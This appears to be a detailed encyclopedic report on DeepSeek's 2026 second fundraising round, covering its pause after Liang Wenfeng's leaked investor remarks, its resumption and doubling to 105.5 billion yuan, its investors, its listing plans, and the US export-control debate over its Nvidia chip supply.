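Many small investors blamed quantitative funds like High-Flyer. These funds often buy rising shares and sell falling ones, and they sell automatically once their losses reach a set limit. If many follow similar rules, one fund's sales push prices down far enough to make the next one sell. An essay on 虎嗅网 accepted that these sales had worsened the fall but argued that they had not started it. It blamed outside shocks, profit-taking, and new listings that drew money away from existing shares.

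High-Flyer's own clients also lost money in July. All nine of the funds whose results were on display fell by more than 20% that month, the worst by 22.15%, according to *梁文锋旗下幻方量化，多只产品年内收益转负，9只产品7月跌幅超过20%* (李, 2026). Only one was still up for the year, by 0.04%. The losses make it hard to argue that High-Flyer profited from the slump, though, as the essay on 虎嗅网 notes, a fund can lose money in a crash it helped to make worse.

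Some internet users combined the complaints into a theory that High-Flyer takes money from small investors and gives it to DeepSeek, which uses it to undercut its American rivals, and that High-Flyer then goes back to the market for more. They named this after Liang, with a pun on the Chinese for "virtuous circle". 真故研究室 rejects the theory because the two are separate companies and High-Flyer's latest profits don't set DeepSeek's prices. This objection holds for 2026, when DeepSeek had 31 billion yuan from outsiders, but it holds less well for earlier years, because DeepSeek lived on the fortune Liang had made from trading until that spring.

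The transcript quickly improved Liang's standing. Readers liked a rich founder who said he did not want to build the next ByteDance or Tencent, and who had once considered dropping his chatbot's users but found they would not leave. 林's article, published in DeepSeek's home city, was admiring throughout, praising his restraint over prices and patience about products and leaving out Nvidia and Huawei. Fan and Li's report for Bloomberg, by contrast, highlighted his reliance on Nvidia and China's persistent lag, citing coverage by the Chinese outlet Yicai.

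After DeepSeek released the finished version of V4-Flash on 31 July, pictures of Liang as Superman replaced the jokes about missing models. The good mood ended on 6 August, when the company announced it would raise its API prices.

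## The pause of late July and the reasons given for it

Bloomberg reported the pause on Saturday 25 July 2026, within days of the transcript appearing online. Several investors later told the business magazine Caijing that the second round had stopped. The reason for the pause is much less certain, because it comes only from Bloomberg's sources. They said Liang's frustration was part of the cause but did not explain the rest.

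### What Bloomberg's sources said

Fan and Li cited people familiar with the matter, who asked to remain anonymous because the talks were private. These people said DeepSeek had told some prospective investors orally that they would not be signing investment agreements in the coming days, though they had expected to. The company might resume the process later. The suspension stemmed "in part" from Liang's frustration over online reports of his comments to investors during the first round.

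Fan and Li added that it was unclear whether DeepSeek had told all the prospective investors about the pause, and that the company might still go ahead with the fundraising. DeepSeek did not immediately answer their email about the transcript and the fundraising. Fan and Li did not explain how their sources knew what Liang felt. An investor would know firsthand that DeepSeek had put off the signing, but would probably know the reason only from what the company chose to tell them.

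Reuters said it could not immediately verify Bloomberg's report or reach DeepSeek outside business hours, in a story carried by the Sri Lankan outlet Hiru News. The news broke late on a Saturday evening in China, so DeepSeek's silence that night means little. In early August, the company had still not answered Caijing's questions about the round.

### What later versions added

The story changed quickly as others retold it. A short item on the Chinese financial site CFi, posted just after midnight in China, called Liang's displeasure the "main reason" for the pause. The Next Web's *DeepSeek pauses its second fundraising round after founder’s leaked investor comments* said Liang gave investors the news himself and dated Bloomberg's report to Friday. Liang may have made some of the calls, but Bloomberg's sources did not say so. The Next Web also dropped the word "some", so it sounded as if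 DeepSeek had told every investor. Bloomberg's opening sentence is easy to misread the same way, since it refers to "prospective investors" and the qualification comes only later.

A longer article on CFi the next morning cited Bloomberg for Liang's displeasure. It added that he had ordered his team to review how it disclosed information and communicated with investors, and that preparations for the stock-market listing would stop too. Neither of these added claims is in Bloomberg's report. Fan and Li wrote that DeepSeek had begun preparing to list and might file as soon as that year.

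About an hour later, the Chinese outlet Sina Tech published a denial from a DeepSeek insider, whom it had asked about market rumours that Liang had paused the round, ordered the review and perhaps suspended the listing. The insider called the rumours not credible and said that most outside information was false or conjecture. Because the insider was answering several claims at once, some of which may well have been wrong, they may not have been denying the pause itself. *딥시크, 창업자 발언 유출에 2차 펀딩 중단?* (한, 2026), a Korean report on the exchange, reasonably concluded that the remark did not settle what had happened.

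An early August article in Caijing, republished by Wallstreetcn, cited several investors who said the round had opened by mid-July at the latest and stopped suddenly at the end of the month. Their account supports Bloomberg's report of the pause but not its explanation, for which Caijing only repeated earlier press reports about Liang's dissatisfaction.

### The effect on investors

DeepSeek told some investors on a waiting list that it was postponing the signing, according to Caijing. The investors negotiating for shares in the second round included institutions that had failed to get into the first. Some of the first round's venture capital firms and corporate investors were also considering buying more.

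By 4 August, when Caijing's report came out, DeepSeek had resumed the round and planned to sign in late August. But some institutions that had been actively in touch with the company had heard nothing about the restart and believed their access was still on hold. For the investors who had resumed talks, the pause lasted less than two weeks but delayed signing by about a month. Yicai's *China’s DeepSeek Restarts Paused Second Fundraiser at Pre-Money Valuation of USD74.1 Billion* says DeepSeek resumed the round about a month after suspending it, which may confuse the length of the pause with the delay in signing.

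Neither Bloomberg nor Caijing reported that any investor had withdrawn, and investors had little reason to. They had not yet signed, so waiting probably did little more than tie up any money they had set aside, while withdrawing would have meant giving up their place to others.

Demand for shares also seems to have continued after the pause. *DeepSeek Harness负责人吐槽“融资材料”吹过头* (四月, 2026) describes a sales document that circulated on social media in early August, offering access to the round through a 300 million yuan fund with a 10% upfront fee. Someone who put in 100 million yuan would pay 10 million upfront, and perhaps annual fees and a share of the profits later. Chinese wealth managers usually charge 1% to 3% upfront. If only 90 million yuan buys shares, the investor is in effect accepting a valuation of about 555 billion yuan instead of DeepSeek's 500 billion.

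Middlemen had quoted the same 10% fee for DeepSeek shares before, so the pause does not appear to have made access cheaper. This is weak evidence, because a quote doesn't show that anyone paid the fee. 四月 thinks the document came from an intermediary rather than DeepSeek, and a DeepSeek employee mocked its claims about the company's next model. Still, a middleman would have had trouble asking for such a fee if investors had been trying to get out.

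### Anger at the leak, or at the publicity

Liang's frustration is the only explanation that comes from people close to the talks. CFi's longer article connects it with the terms of the first round, in which he took investors' money without giving most of them a vote, and describes both as signs of a strong wish for control. That fit with his character makes the explanation plausible but doesn't confirm it, and Liang has not spoken about the pause.

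A breach of confidence alone does not fully explain the pause, because earlier leaks from the May meeting had not stopped Liang from raising money. Reporters began publishing parts of what was said two days after the meeting, and the first round still went ahead. On 20 June, GMT Eight relayed an account of the same meeting from a media platform affiliated with the Chinese technology outlet 36Kr, and DeepSeek opened the second round within weeks.

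The July leak was different because it gave readers something close to the whole meeting, reached a huge audience and included Liang's remarks about chips. This fits Bloomberg's report, whose sources said he was frustrated by online reports about his comments, which is a complaint about publicity. CFi's headline described him as angry at investors for leaking an internal document. He may have been, but Bloomberg's sources did not say that.

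He also had a practical reason to wait. If DeepSeek had signed another huge deal that week, every report of it would probably have repeated what he said about Nvidia. Waiting a little would let people lose interest. This is an inference, but Caijing's reporting offers some support. Its sources said that DeepSeek and the investors in the talks wanted the resumed round to proceed quietly. If that was the plan, it went badly at first, because news of the pause brought his remarks to foreign readers who were unlikely to read a 42-page PDF in Chinese.

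### Finding or deterring the leaker

Liang may also have wanted the pause to put pressure on whoever leaked the recording. Some of the institutions waiting for shares in the second round had bid in the first, so they or their colleagues may have attended the May meeting. The threat of losing their place might have made them say what they knew, or at least be more careful.

Finding the source of the leak would have been hard. GMT Eight describes the meeting as virtual, so anyone attending could have recorded it without the others noticing. The recording could also have been shared among many people. 林 reports that the partners in one of the vehicles holding first-round money included large internet companies, several firms listed on mainland exchanges and Zhong Shanshan, founder of the bottled-water company Nongfu Spring. Each would have had staff and advisers working on the investment.

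No report describes DeepSeek questioning investors, asking for new promises of confidentiality or excluding anyone over the leak. The closest is CFi's article, which mentions a review of disclosure but gives no source for it, and the insider dismissed that claim along with other rumours. Some institutions had not heard about the restart, perhaps because DeepSeek was now dealing with a smaller group it trusted more, but they could equally have been lower on its list. DeepSeek did not exclude the first round's investors as a group, because one of them, Monolith, was in talks to take part by 6 August, according to DealStreetAsia's *DeepSeek resumes funding round seeking $74b valuation*.

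The pause did little to deter leaks. Several dealmakers told Caijing about the restart, including the price and the planned signing date, while the participants were hoping to avoid publicity.

### Legal exposure from the chip remarks

Liang's most dangerous statement in the transcript is that DeepSeek can acquire some "noncompliant" chips. An investor about to sign would want to know what he meant. Investment agreements usually contain warranties, in which the company states that it has followed the law and accepts liability if that is untrue. The leak gave investors' lawyers an obvious reason to look at those clauses again, and it gave DeepSeek's lawyers a reason to be careful about what the company promised.

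This could explain why Liang tolerated the leaks of May and June but not the one in July, which gave foreign officials something to ask about. But the link to the pause is only an inference. Fan and Li mention his reliance on Nvidia but not the noncompliant cards, and they report no source raising a legal problem. Less than two weeks is also a short time to examine how a company bought its chips, though it would be enough to redraft a few clauses.

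The OECD database entry *DeepSeek Faces Regulatory Scrutiny After AI Chip Acquisition Leak* (2026) presents the legal explanation as established. It states that the leak revealed illegal purchases of American AI chips, confirmed US allegations and triggered regulatory scrutiny in both the United States and China. The page labels this summary as AI-generated and warns readers not to take it as the OECD's official view. The transcript does not support the summary, since Liang said only what DeepSeek could buy. Neither Bloomberg nor Caijing reported that a regulator was involved in the pause.

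The remarks were also politically awkward. The Next Web notes that they became public while Beijing was promoting the idea that Chinese AI companies were rapidly catching up. No source reports that an official called Liang about them, and the Chinese press did not treat the subject as forbidden. Yicai reported his comments about Nvidia that week, and 林 covered his comments about the gap with the United States the day before Bloomberg's story.

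### The approaching listing

DeepSeek was about to apply for a listing, and a company's prospectus must agree with what it has told investors elsewhere. In May, Liang had forecast revenue and discussed margins. Once these remarks were public, regulators or future shareholders could compare them with the official figures. A cautious lawyer might well have recommended a pause to review the remarks.

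But the listing was also a reason to hurry, since DeepSeek could prepare an application more easily once it knew who its shareholders were. A long suspension would have put the timetable at risk. The listing is therefore more consistent with a short pause than an open-ended one, and may help explain why DeepSeek resumed so soon.

The evidence that it contributed to the pause is weak. Bloomberg reported the preparations as background, and the claim that Liang had stopped them comes from the same unsourced account as the report of the disclosure review.

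### V4 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek was also late with the finished version of V4. An investor close to the company told Caijing in late July that DeepSeek was under considerable pressure in training new models. When the funding talks resumed, DeepSeek had released only the smaller V4-Flash and had not given a date for V4-Pro.

DeepSeek was known for low prices, so price competition from OpenAI was a serious problem. OpenAI had cut the price of the cheapest model in its GPT-5.6 series by 80%, and Caijing reports that for a time GPT-5.6 offered better value than DeepSeek's models at the same level of ability.

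Moonshot's recent funding round showed how much a new model could raise a company's valuation. When the round opened in June, some middlemen went days without finding buyers for their allotments, and existing shareholders were selling at a valuation of $18 billion. After Moonshot released Kimi K3, which drew attention around the world, buyers competed for the shares and some sellers raised their prices on the spot. The round closed in late July at a valuation of about $31.5 billion, 75% above that of the earlier sales, and Moonshot immediately began seeking money at a $50 billion valuation.

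DeepSeek could have concluded from this that it should wait for V4. If it signed just before a strong release, it would sell its shares too cheaply. If it signed while V4 was late and attention was on K3, investors might ask for better terms. The dates fit this explanation. Caijing reported the restart four days after V4-Flash came out, and Bloomberg described DeepSeek as "riding high" on the new model, according to PYMNTS's *DeepSeek Resumes Funding Round to Raise $8 Billion*. V4-Flash also restored DeepSeek's price advantage and topped the weekly usage ranking on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models.

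DeepSeek's target valuation is evidence against this explanation. Bloomberg reported a target of at least 480 billion yuan before the pause and close to 500 billion afterwards, a rise of about 4%. Reuters had already reported 500 billion in July, so there may have been no increase. If Liang had stopped the round to get a better price, he could have asked for much more after the success of V4-Flash, or waited for V4-Pro. Caijing describes the pressure on DeepSeek in detail but does not connect it with the pause. The new model probably made it easier for DeepSeek to return to investors, but there is less reason to think that the company paused because it did not yet have the model.

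## The round resumes and doubles, August to October 2026

DeepSeek reopened its second round in early August 2026 with a target of 50 billion yuan and closed it in October with about 105.5 billion. The price per share was no lower than investors had expected to pay in July, and nearly all of the first round's backers invested again. The pause seems to have delayed the round but done DeepSeek little other harm.

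### From 50 billion yuan to 105.5 billion

When the talks resumed, the plan was to sign quietly in late August at a pre-money valuation of 500 billion yuan, but August passed without a signing. On 9 September, *传DeepSeek聘请中信证券筹备科创板IPO* (智通财经, 2026) described the round as close to finished and still raising 50 billion yuan. About two weeks later, The Information's *DeepSeek’s Annualized Revenue Hits $1 Billion as Startup Finalizes $7.5 Billion Fundraising* reported that DeepSeek was still finalizing the round at roughly that size.

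The round then grew quickly. Press reports of 6 October put it at 80 billion yuan. On 22 October the Wall Street Journal reported that DeepSeek had completed it at $15 billion, or about 100 billion yuan, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly raises $15 billion ahead of potential Shanghai IPO* (2026). *China's AI leader DeepSeek raises $15B* (Gonzalez, 2026) noted that the company had raised its target twice. At the end of the month, The Information's *Behind DeepSeek's $16 Billion Funding* gave the final figure as 105.5 billion yuan.

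Yicai Global attributes the increase to overwhelming demand. According to *刚刚，梁文锋千亿融资细节曝光* (智东西, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of The Information's article, DeepSeek doubled the round because Nvidia's best chips kept getting more expensive and because it wanted protection in case AI turned out to be a bubble. Both explanations are probably true, since demand explains why DeepSeek could sell more shares but not why it wanted to. If so, the dependence on Nvidia that had embarrassed Liang in July had by October become a reason to raise more money.

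DeepSeek did not raise its price as the round grew, so each increase meant selling more of the company.

| Stage | New money, billion yuan | Pre-money valuation, billion yuan | Share of DeepSeek sold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum target, July | 10 | 480 | 2.0% |
| Resumption, August | 50 | 500 | 9.1% |
| Reports of 6 October | 80 | 500 | 13.8% |
| Reports of 22 October | 100 | 500 | 16.7% |
| Final size | 105.5 | 500 | 17.4% |

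Liang had limited his dilution in the first round by buying two-fifths of the shares himself. This time he seems to have bought none. *DeepSeek新一轮千亿级融资落地* (IT之家, 2026) reports that he now owns about 67.4% of DeepSeek, directly and indirectly, which means he owned nearly 82% before the round.

### What the company register confirms

DeepSeek has not announced the round, but the Chinese company register shows that it took place. IT之家 reports that on 17 November the register added a partnership called Hangzhou Chengyan as a shareholder. The partnership has 31 outside partners, and *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？* (郑, 2026) puts its stake in DeepSeek at 17.265%.

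The register doesn't give the price, but the shares it lists support the press figures. Tencent holds 9.5653% of the partnership. If it paid 10 billion yuan, as several outlets reported, all the partners together paid 104.5 billion. That total is probably right, because it also turns the other partners' percentages into round sums: 8 billion yuan for China Mobile, 7.5 billion for Monolith and 1 billion for the carmaker Geely.

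The missing 1 billion yuan probably came from the National AI Industry Investment Fund. The Information reported that the fund had invested that much again, but the fund isn't among the 31 partners. DeepSeek's registered capital, the nominal sum that Chinese companies use to divide ownership, grew by slightly more than the partnership received. The difference is about 0.16% of the company, which would have cost about 1 billion yuan at the same price. The fund had bought its first-round shares directly, and most likely did so again.

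The same figures suggest that the widely reported valuation of 615.5 billion yuan, given by Yicai Global and others, is wrong. If 104.5 billion yuan bought 17.265% of DeepSeek, the company was worth 605.5 billion including the new money. Subtracting the 105.5 billion raised leaves 500 billion, the pre-money valuation announced to investors in August. The extra 10 billion may be a copying error.

The register also helps establish what DeepSeek was worth in June. *DeepSeek首轮融资落地* (科创板日报, 2026) puts the state AI fund's first stake at about 0.28%. The fund reportedly paid 980 million yuan for it, which implies a post-money valuation of about 350 billion. At the 400 billion given by most press reports, and repeated in September in *知情人士证实DeepSeek备战科创板IPO* (金融界, 2026), the same money would have bought only about 0.25%. The lower valuation also matches the calculation based on the filing by Korrun,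 the listed company that had invested through a fund, so it is more likely to be right.

| June valuation including the new money, billion yuan | Basis | First-round investors' gain at 500 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 330 | Later press account | 52% |
| 350 | State fund's registered stake; Korrun's filing | 43% |
| 400 | Most press reports from June | 25% |
| 418.5 | Reported pre-money valuation of 367.5, plus 51 | 19% |

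The first investors have gained 43% in about four months, but they can't realize the gain yet because they agreed not to sell for five years.

### Old and new investors

The table below gives the amounts for both rounds. Most of the second-round amounts are each partner's registered share multiplied by the total of 104.5 billion yuan.

| Investor | Business | First round, billion yuan | Second round, billion yuan |
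|---|---|---|---|
| Tencent | Internet services and games | 10 | 10 |
| CATL and affiliates | Batteries | 5 | 10 |
| China Mobile | State telecoms operator | – | 8 |
| CITIC Securities | State-backed investment bank | – | 8 |
| Monolith | Venture capital | 3 | 7.5 |
| Fund linked to China Life | State insurer | – | 5 |
| IDG Capital | Venture capital | 3 | 3.5 |
| Loyal Valley Capital; Shixiang | Investment | 1.5 each | 3.5 each |
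| Boyu Capital; CPE Yuanfeng | Private equity | – | 3.5 each |
| Shixi Capital | Investment firm linked to the chip designer GigaDevice | – | 3.5 |
| China Telecom | State telecoms operator | – | 3 |
| Meituan; vivo; Midea | Delivery; phones; home appliances | – | 3 each |
| Gaorong; Legend Capital | Venture capital | – | 3 each |
| Luxshare | Electronics manufacturing | – | 2.9 |
| NetEase | Games and internet services | 3 | 2.5 |
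| CICC | State-backed investment bank | – | 2 |
| Fund linked to SMIC | State-backed chipmaker | – | 1.7 |
| National AI Industry Investment Fund | State investment fund | 0.98 | 1 |
| JD.com | Online retail | 3 | – |
| Liang Wenfeng | DeepSeek's founder | 20 | – |

The remaining 8 billion yuan or so came from GigaDevice, the travel company Ctrip, the social network Xiaohongshu, Geely and two smaller investment firms.

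The biggest change is in the state's share of the round, which The Information put at 27%, up from 2% in June. The state-backed investors in the table account for about the same share if SMIC's fund is included. But their stakes total less than 5% of DeepSeek, and most of these investors have no vote. As in the first round, the partners put their money into a vehicle run by a company that Liang controls, and he owns 99% of it.

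The list of 31 also understates how many companies now have money in DeepSeek. *DeepSeek，千亿融资落地* (科创板日报, 2026) reports that Monolith's fund alone has 13 listed companies among its backers, including the video site Bilibili, the bubble-tea chain Mixue, the mining company Zijin and the AI processor designer MetaX. DeepSeek wanted industrial investors that could help its business, but some still had to invest through a fund like Monolith's.

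### Higher API prices

DeepSeek announced higher API prices on 6 August, just after the round resumed. ChinaTechNews (2026) calls the increase significant and the second in a row.

DeepSeek could have raised its price several times over and still charged much less than its competitor Zhipu. When the finished V4-Flash came out on 31 July, DeepSeek charged $0.28 per million output tokens, according to Wallstreetcn. Zhipu charged $4.29 for its GLM-5.2, about 15 times as much. V4-Flash scored 50 on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of model intelligence, and GLM-5.2 scored 51.

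DeepSeek also earned very little at the old price for how much V4-Flash was used. The model handled 7.1 trillion tokens in one week on OpenRouter. At $0.28 per million tokens, that would have brought DeepSeek about $2 million, or roughly $100 million over a year. The real figure must have been lower, because AI companies charge less for the text a model reads than for the text it writes, and other companies can run V4-Flash too.

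DeepSeek's annualized revenue rose to $1 billion by late September, which The Information's sources attributed to both the higher prices and the models' continued popularity. This doesn't prove Liang was right that customers were indifferent to price, since demand for the new model might have grown even faster at the old price.

The growth made the second round look cheaper. A valuation of 500 billion yuan, or about $74 billion, would have been at least 148 times annualized revenue in July but was 74 times by late September.

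### What the pause cost

Investors who had expected to sign in late July had to wait until October, a delay of up to three months. The pause accounts for less than two weeks of that delay. DeepSeek presumably spent some of the remaining time finding and vetting investors for the doubled round, but it had already missed its August date while the target was still 50 billion yuan, so the larger target can't explain the whole delay.

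DeepSeek may not have been ready to complete the round in July. *DeepSeek千亿融资落地？31家出资方浮出水面* (Yicai, 2026) reports that Hangzhou Chengyan, the partnership that holds the new investors' money, was set up only in August. DeepSeek may have planned to use another vehicle, or to have investors sign before it created the partnership, but either way it had some paperwork left to do.

The delay cost DeepSeek little because it already had so much money in the bank. At the 2% interest rate Liang had mentioned in May, three months' interest on 50 billion yuan is 250 million yuan, or 0.5%. Rising chip prices could have cost DeepSeek more, but only if it had run out of money to buy chips during the delay, which is unlikely so soon after the first round.

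The price did not fall either. The pre-money valuation was 480 billion yuan or slightly more before the pause and 500 billion after it. It is harder to know whether DeepSeek could have got a higher price. Its revenue doubled between July and September, and investors wanted far more shares than it had first offered, which would normally push up the price. If DeepSeek had raised the same 105.5 billion yuan at a pre-money valuation of 600 billion, it would have sold 15% of the company instead of 17.4%. Existing shareholders gave up the difference, about 2.5 percentage points, but there is no sign that the leak forced them to. Liang may have preferred to keep the price he had already offered.

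Eight of the first round's nine outside investors returned. Together they put in about 41.5 billion yuan, up from 28 billion in June, and only NetEase invested noticeably less than before. JD.com is missing from the register. It may have decided that its earlier 3 billion yuan was enough, or it may have invested through someone else's fund. No report connects its absence with the leak.

A few other investors stayed out. In September 智通财经 named state investors from the city of Hefei among the new backers, but they are not on the list of 31 either. 科创板日报 reports that one state investor, which it does not name, dropped out because its rules barred it from joining the partnership. Others hesitated after working out their returns net of taxes and fees. DeepSeek turned away an investor that several fund managers had wanted to bring in. None of these reasons concerns Liang's remarks, though an investor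 put off by the remarks would have had little reason to tell a journalist.

### Why investors stayed

Investors wanted to put in more money than DeepSeek would accept, even after the round doubled. Perhaps 50 billion yuan of demand went unmet in the first round, and a person close to the deal told 科创板日报 that first-round investors got priority in the second. Anyone who withdrew in July would therefore have given up a place that other investors wanted.

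Many of them had also heard the remarks before. Liang had made the comments in May to first-round investors, who supplied about 39% of the money in the second round. They had known about his reliance on Nvidia and his view of China's lag when they first invested, so all they learned from the July leak was that the remarks had become public.

The transcript may even have been useful to new investors. According to 科创板日报, DeepSeek gave investors in the second round few documents about the company. When some asked through their fund managers for better terms, they were usually told there was nothing to negotiate. These investors could learn more from the leaked PDF than from DeepSeek. Some of it was discouraging, but it also included Liang's account of his costs, margins and research plans.

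The investors' lack of votes also helped Liang. In most companies, shareholders can replace the management or block the next share sale if a founder embarrasses the business. DeepSeek's investors could only decide whether to buy, and at 500 billion yuan most of them wanted to.

Finally, many of the new investors wanted something other than a quick profit. 科创板日报 reports that most of the industrial investors were interested in working with DeepSeek, and that some of the internet companies will do so. China Mobile and China Telecom sell cloud computing, vivo makes phones that could run DeepSeek's models, and SMIC makes chips. A good relationship with DeepSeek could be worth more to them than a small change in its share price. Many investors also said they invested partly to support Chinese AI models. For an investor with that aim, Liang's statement that China was behind because it lacked compute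 was a reason to give him money to buy more.

This explanation works less well for the venture capital and private equity firms, which together put in about 31 billion yuan and have to earn a return for their own backers. But they were betting that DeepSeek would be worth much more in several years, and little in the transcript would change that bet. American export controls and Chinese labs' shortage of chips were already public knowledge.

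### The fall in AI shares

DeepSeek was also lucky with its timing. Nvidia's slide from its October record was part of a wider fall in AI shares, which also hit two of DeepSeek's Chinese competitors listed in Hong Kong, Zhipu (also called Z.AI) and MiniMax. If the delay had kept DeepSeek negotiating into November, investors could have cited its rivals' falling share prices and asked for a discount.

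It also makes the decision to double the round look shrewd. DeepSeek reportedly wanted the extra money partly in case of a bubble, and it collected commitments for twice its target just before the market fell. Liang now has money that would probably have been harder to raise a month later. The people who bought the extra shares are worse placed, because they paid a price set in August and listed AI companies have since become cheaper.

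The second round is therefore a poor guide to what investors would pay for DeepSeek today. The next good measure will be its stock-market listing.

### Progress towards a listing

DeepSeek has kept to the listing plan reported in July, before the pause, although Liang used to say that he was in no hurry to list the company and that a listing was not his goal. In September it hired CITIC Securities to prepare a listing on the STAR Market, and people familiar with the matter told Reuters that it aimed to begin the process by the end of the year. They said it had not decided on a date, a valuation or how much to raise, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly hires CITIC Securities for Shanghai STAR Market IPO* (2026).

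CITIC Securities then became one of DeepSeek's largest new investors, paying 8 billion yuan for an indirect stake of about 1.3%. The stake gives the bank a good reason to want the listing to succeed, but also a reason to favour a high price, which future shareholders may want to keep in mind when they read its advice.

In late September DeepSeek hired its first chief financial officer (CFO), Yan Wentao, a former partner at the venture arm of the investment firm Hillhouse. A company needs a CFO before it lists, because regulators will question its accounts in detail. DeepSeek has more to explain than most companies, including two partnerships whose investors have no votes, revenue that grew more than tenfold in a year, and any difference between its prospectus and what Liang said in May.

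On 24 November DeepSeek also expanded its registered line of business to include telecoms services, which cover running data centres and online platforms, and the import and export of goods and technology. It still needs separate licences for the telecoms services.

As of mid-November, DeepSeek reportedly planned to submit its prospectus at the end of 2026 and to list in 2027. The Wall Street Journal's sources thought it could list early in the year. Before filing, a Chinese company must go through tutoring, in which its bank trains the managers in the rules for listed companies and local regulators check the result. This normally takes at least three months. On 9 September, CITIC Securities was still examining DeepSeek's business and the two had not signed a tutoring agreement. Even if they signed one soon afterwards, tutoring would have run until about mid-December. Filing by the end of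 the year is possible but leaves almost no time to spare, so filing in early 2027 looks more likely.

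## DeepSeek's chip supply after the leak

DeepSeek now serves one of its models, V4.1 Flash, to customers on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, but it has not shown that it can train a leading model without Nvidia chips. US officials, members of Congress and Nvidia are not known to have responded publicly to Liang's remark that DeepSeek could buy "noncompliant" cards, even though Congress spent late 2026 asking how Nvidia's chips reach China.

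### What Washington already suspected

In April 2025 the US House select committee on China reported that DeepSeek was apparently using tens of thousands of Nvidia chips that needed an export licence. The committee relied on an estimate by SemiAnalysis, Dylan Patel's research firm, that DeepSeek had access to at least 60,000 Nvidia chips: 30,000 H20s and 10,000 each of the A100, H800 and H100.

Having these chips did not necessarily break the law. High-Flyer bought its A100s before the export controls began, and Nvidia designed the H800 and H20 to comply with them. Only the H100s, a sixth of the total, would have needed a licence from the start, and DeepSeek may have rented some of those abroad.

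The estimate, like Patel's earlier guess of 50,000, is hard to reconcile with the transcript. The 60,000 chips would equal about 27,000 H100s, but Liang's account implies that DeepSeek had at most 10,000 H100-equivalents before the spring of 2026, unless he left out rented chips. He was asking for money to buy more chips, so he had no reason to make DeepSeek's supply look large.

According to the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: Nvidia Products Used by DeepSeek, People's Liberation Army* (2026), its chairman, John Moolenaar, wrote to the commerce secretary in January 2026 that Nvidia had given DeepSeek extensive technical support and that the Chinese military now used DeepSeek's technology. He based the first claim on documents Nvidia had handed over. Nvidia described the relationship as a way to improve its own products.

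Two weeks before the letter, the US had begun to consider licences for some advanced chips case by case instead of presuming it would refuse, as Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. This gave Chinese buyers a legal route to Nvidia's H200, but someone had to certify that the chips would not serve military purposes. Moolenaar wanted strict enforcement even if it stopped all H200 sales to China. His recent allegations about DeepSeek would make it an awkward applicant.

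Disagreements over terms held up the H200 shipments, according to GDN Online. It also reports that DeepSeek has acknowledged using Nvidia chips but has not commented on whether they were restricted ones. *DeepSeek made its upcoming 4.0 model available for performance testing* reports that a US official told Reuters DeepSeek had trained V4 on Nvidia's top chips in China. The basis for the official's claim is unclear.

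### Chinese-owned buyers abroad

On 31 May 2026, eleven days after Liang's meeting with investors, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) addressed another route to advanced chips, through Chinese companies' overseas subsidiaries. Its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) confirmed that exporters need a licence to supply these chips to any company whose ultimate parent is in China, wherever the company itself is.

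The requirement dated from November 2023. In January 2025 the Biden administration moved it into a new worldwide licensing rule, and in May 2025 the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce that rule's new requirements. Some exporters then asked whether the older requirement still applied, and BIS took a year to confirm publicly that it did.

Nobody knows how many chips Chinese companies bought in the meantime. Tom's Hardware's *US closes loophole* (2026) reports a claim that they bought hundreds of thousands and cites a 366% jump in AI chip shipments to Malaysia. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* describes the number as unclear.

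This loophole could explain Liang's "noncompliant" cards, because a foreign subsidiary could have bought chips of doubtful legality without smuggling them. But there is no evidence that DeepSeek bought chips this way, and the explanation doesn't fit his remark well. He said that larger internet companies needed Huawei's chips more than DeepSeek did because DeepSeek had access to such cards, yet a company like Tencent could have used a foreign subsidiary just as easily.

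The BIS guidance also allowed legitimate data-centre operators to keep using the chips they already had until further notice. It did not mention customers who rent computing time from someone else's data centre. In 2025, the select committee had recommended controls on such remote access. Without them, a Chinese lab may be able to train a model on chips it could not legally import.

### No reply to the "noncompliant" remark

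In a letter published on 10 August, less than three weeks after the PDF spread, Moolenaar urged BIS to close gaps in its chip rules. He had an obvious chance to bring up the remark there, but the Select Committee on China's *Moolenaar: AI Chipmaker End-User Restrictions Undermined by Loopholes* (2026) quotes the letter at length and does not mention DeepSeek. His concern was Huawei, which he said had obtained millions of Ascend processor dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC through a front company in 2023 and 2024. He wanted BIS to confirm that factories like TSMC's must still check who their customers are. This also affects DeepSeek, which now depends partly on Huawei's output.

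Congress took up the broader subject of chip exports to China in November, after a spy scandal involving Nvidia's Jensen Huang. House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a growing consensus for limiting them, according to CNA's *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt* (2026). Lawmakers also wanted to examine how the Commerce Department had handled export policy, Mollenkamp (2026) reported in *Calls for Nvidia probes, new chip export limits intensify*.

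Four senior members of the House then questioned Huang and Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, under oath on 1 and 2 December. Gregory Meeks, a Democrat, concluded that nobody had really been in charge of export compliance at Nvidia. He told reporters that Huang had named Teter as the person in charge, but Teter had denied it. *Nvidia lawyer's comments show no one oversaw export controls, US lawmakers say* (2026) also quotes Brian Mast, a Republican, who thought Nvidia had the controls of a company that makes chips for video games.

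On 3 December senators asked Huang how many chips buyers had diverted to China. McGuire (2026) discusses this question in *After Jensen Huang's Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* The next day, Moolenaar and Mast released the transcript of Huang's House interview and called for an export-control law before the end of the year. None of the excerpts highlighted in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Chairmen Moolenaar and Mast Release Complete Transcript of Jensen Huang Transcribed Interview* (2026) is about DeepSeek.

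The silence is understandable, because Liang did not name a chip, a seller or a law, DeepSeek had not confirmed the text, and several of the shorter versions left the remark out. ChinaTalk published it in English in August, so anyone in Washington who followed the company could have read it. But the select committee already believed that DeepSeek used restricted chips, and an ambiguous sentence from an unconfirmed document would have added little to its case.

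A new law could end the licensing of H200s or restrict rentals, which would affect DeepSeek far more than a public rebuke. Pressure from Congress is likely to last, because Democrats take control of the House in January 2027 and Meeks, who is in line to lead the Foreign Affairs Committee, was as critical of Nvidia as Mast.

### The transcript and the case for export controls

No prominent advocate on either side of the export-control debate seems to have publicly cited the transcript, though both sides could find support in it for their existing arguments.

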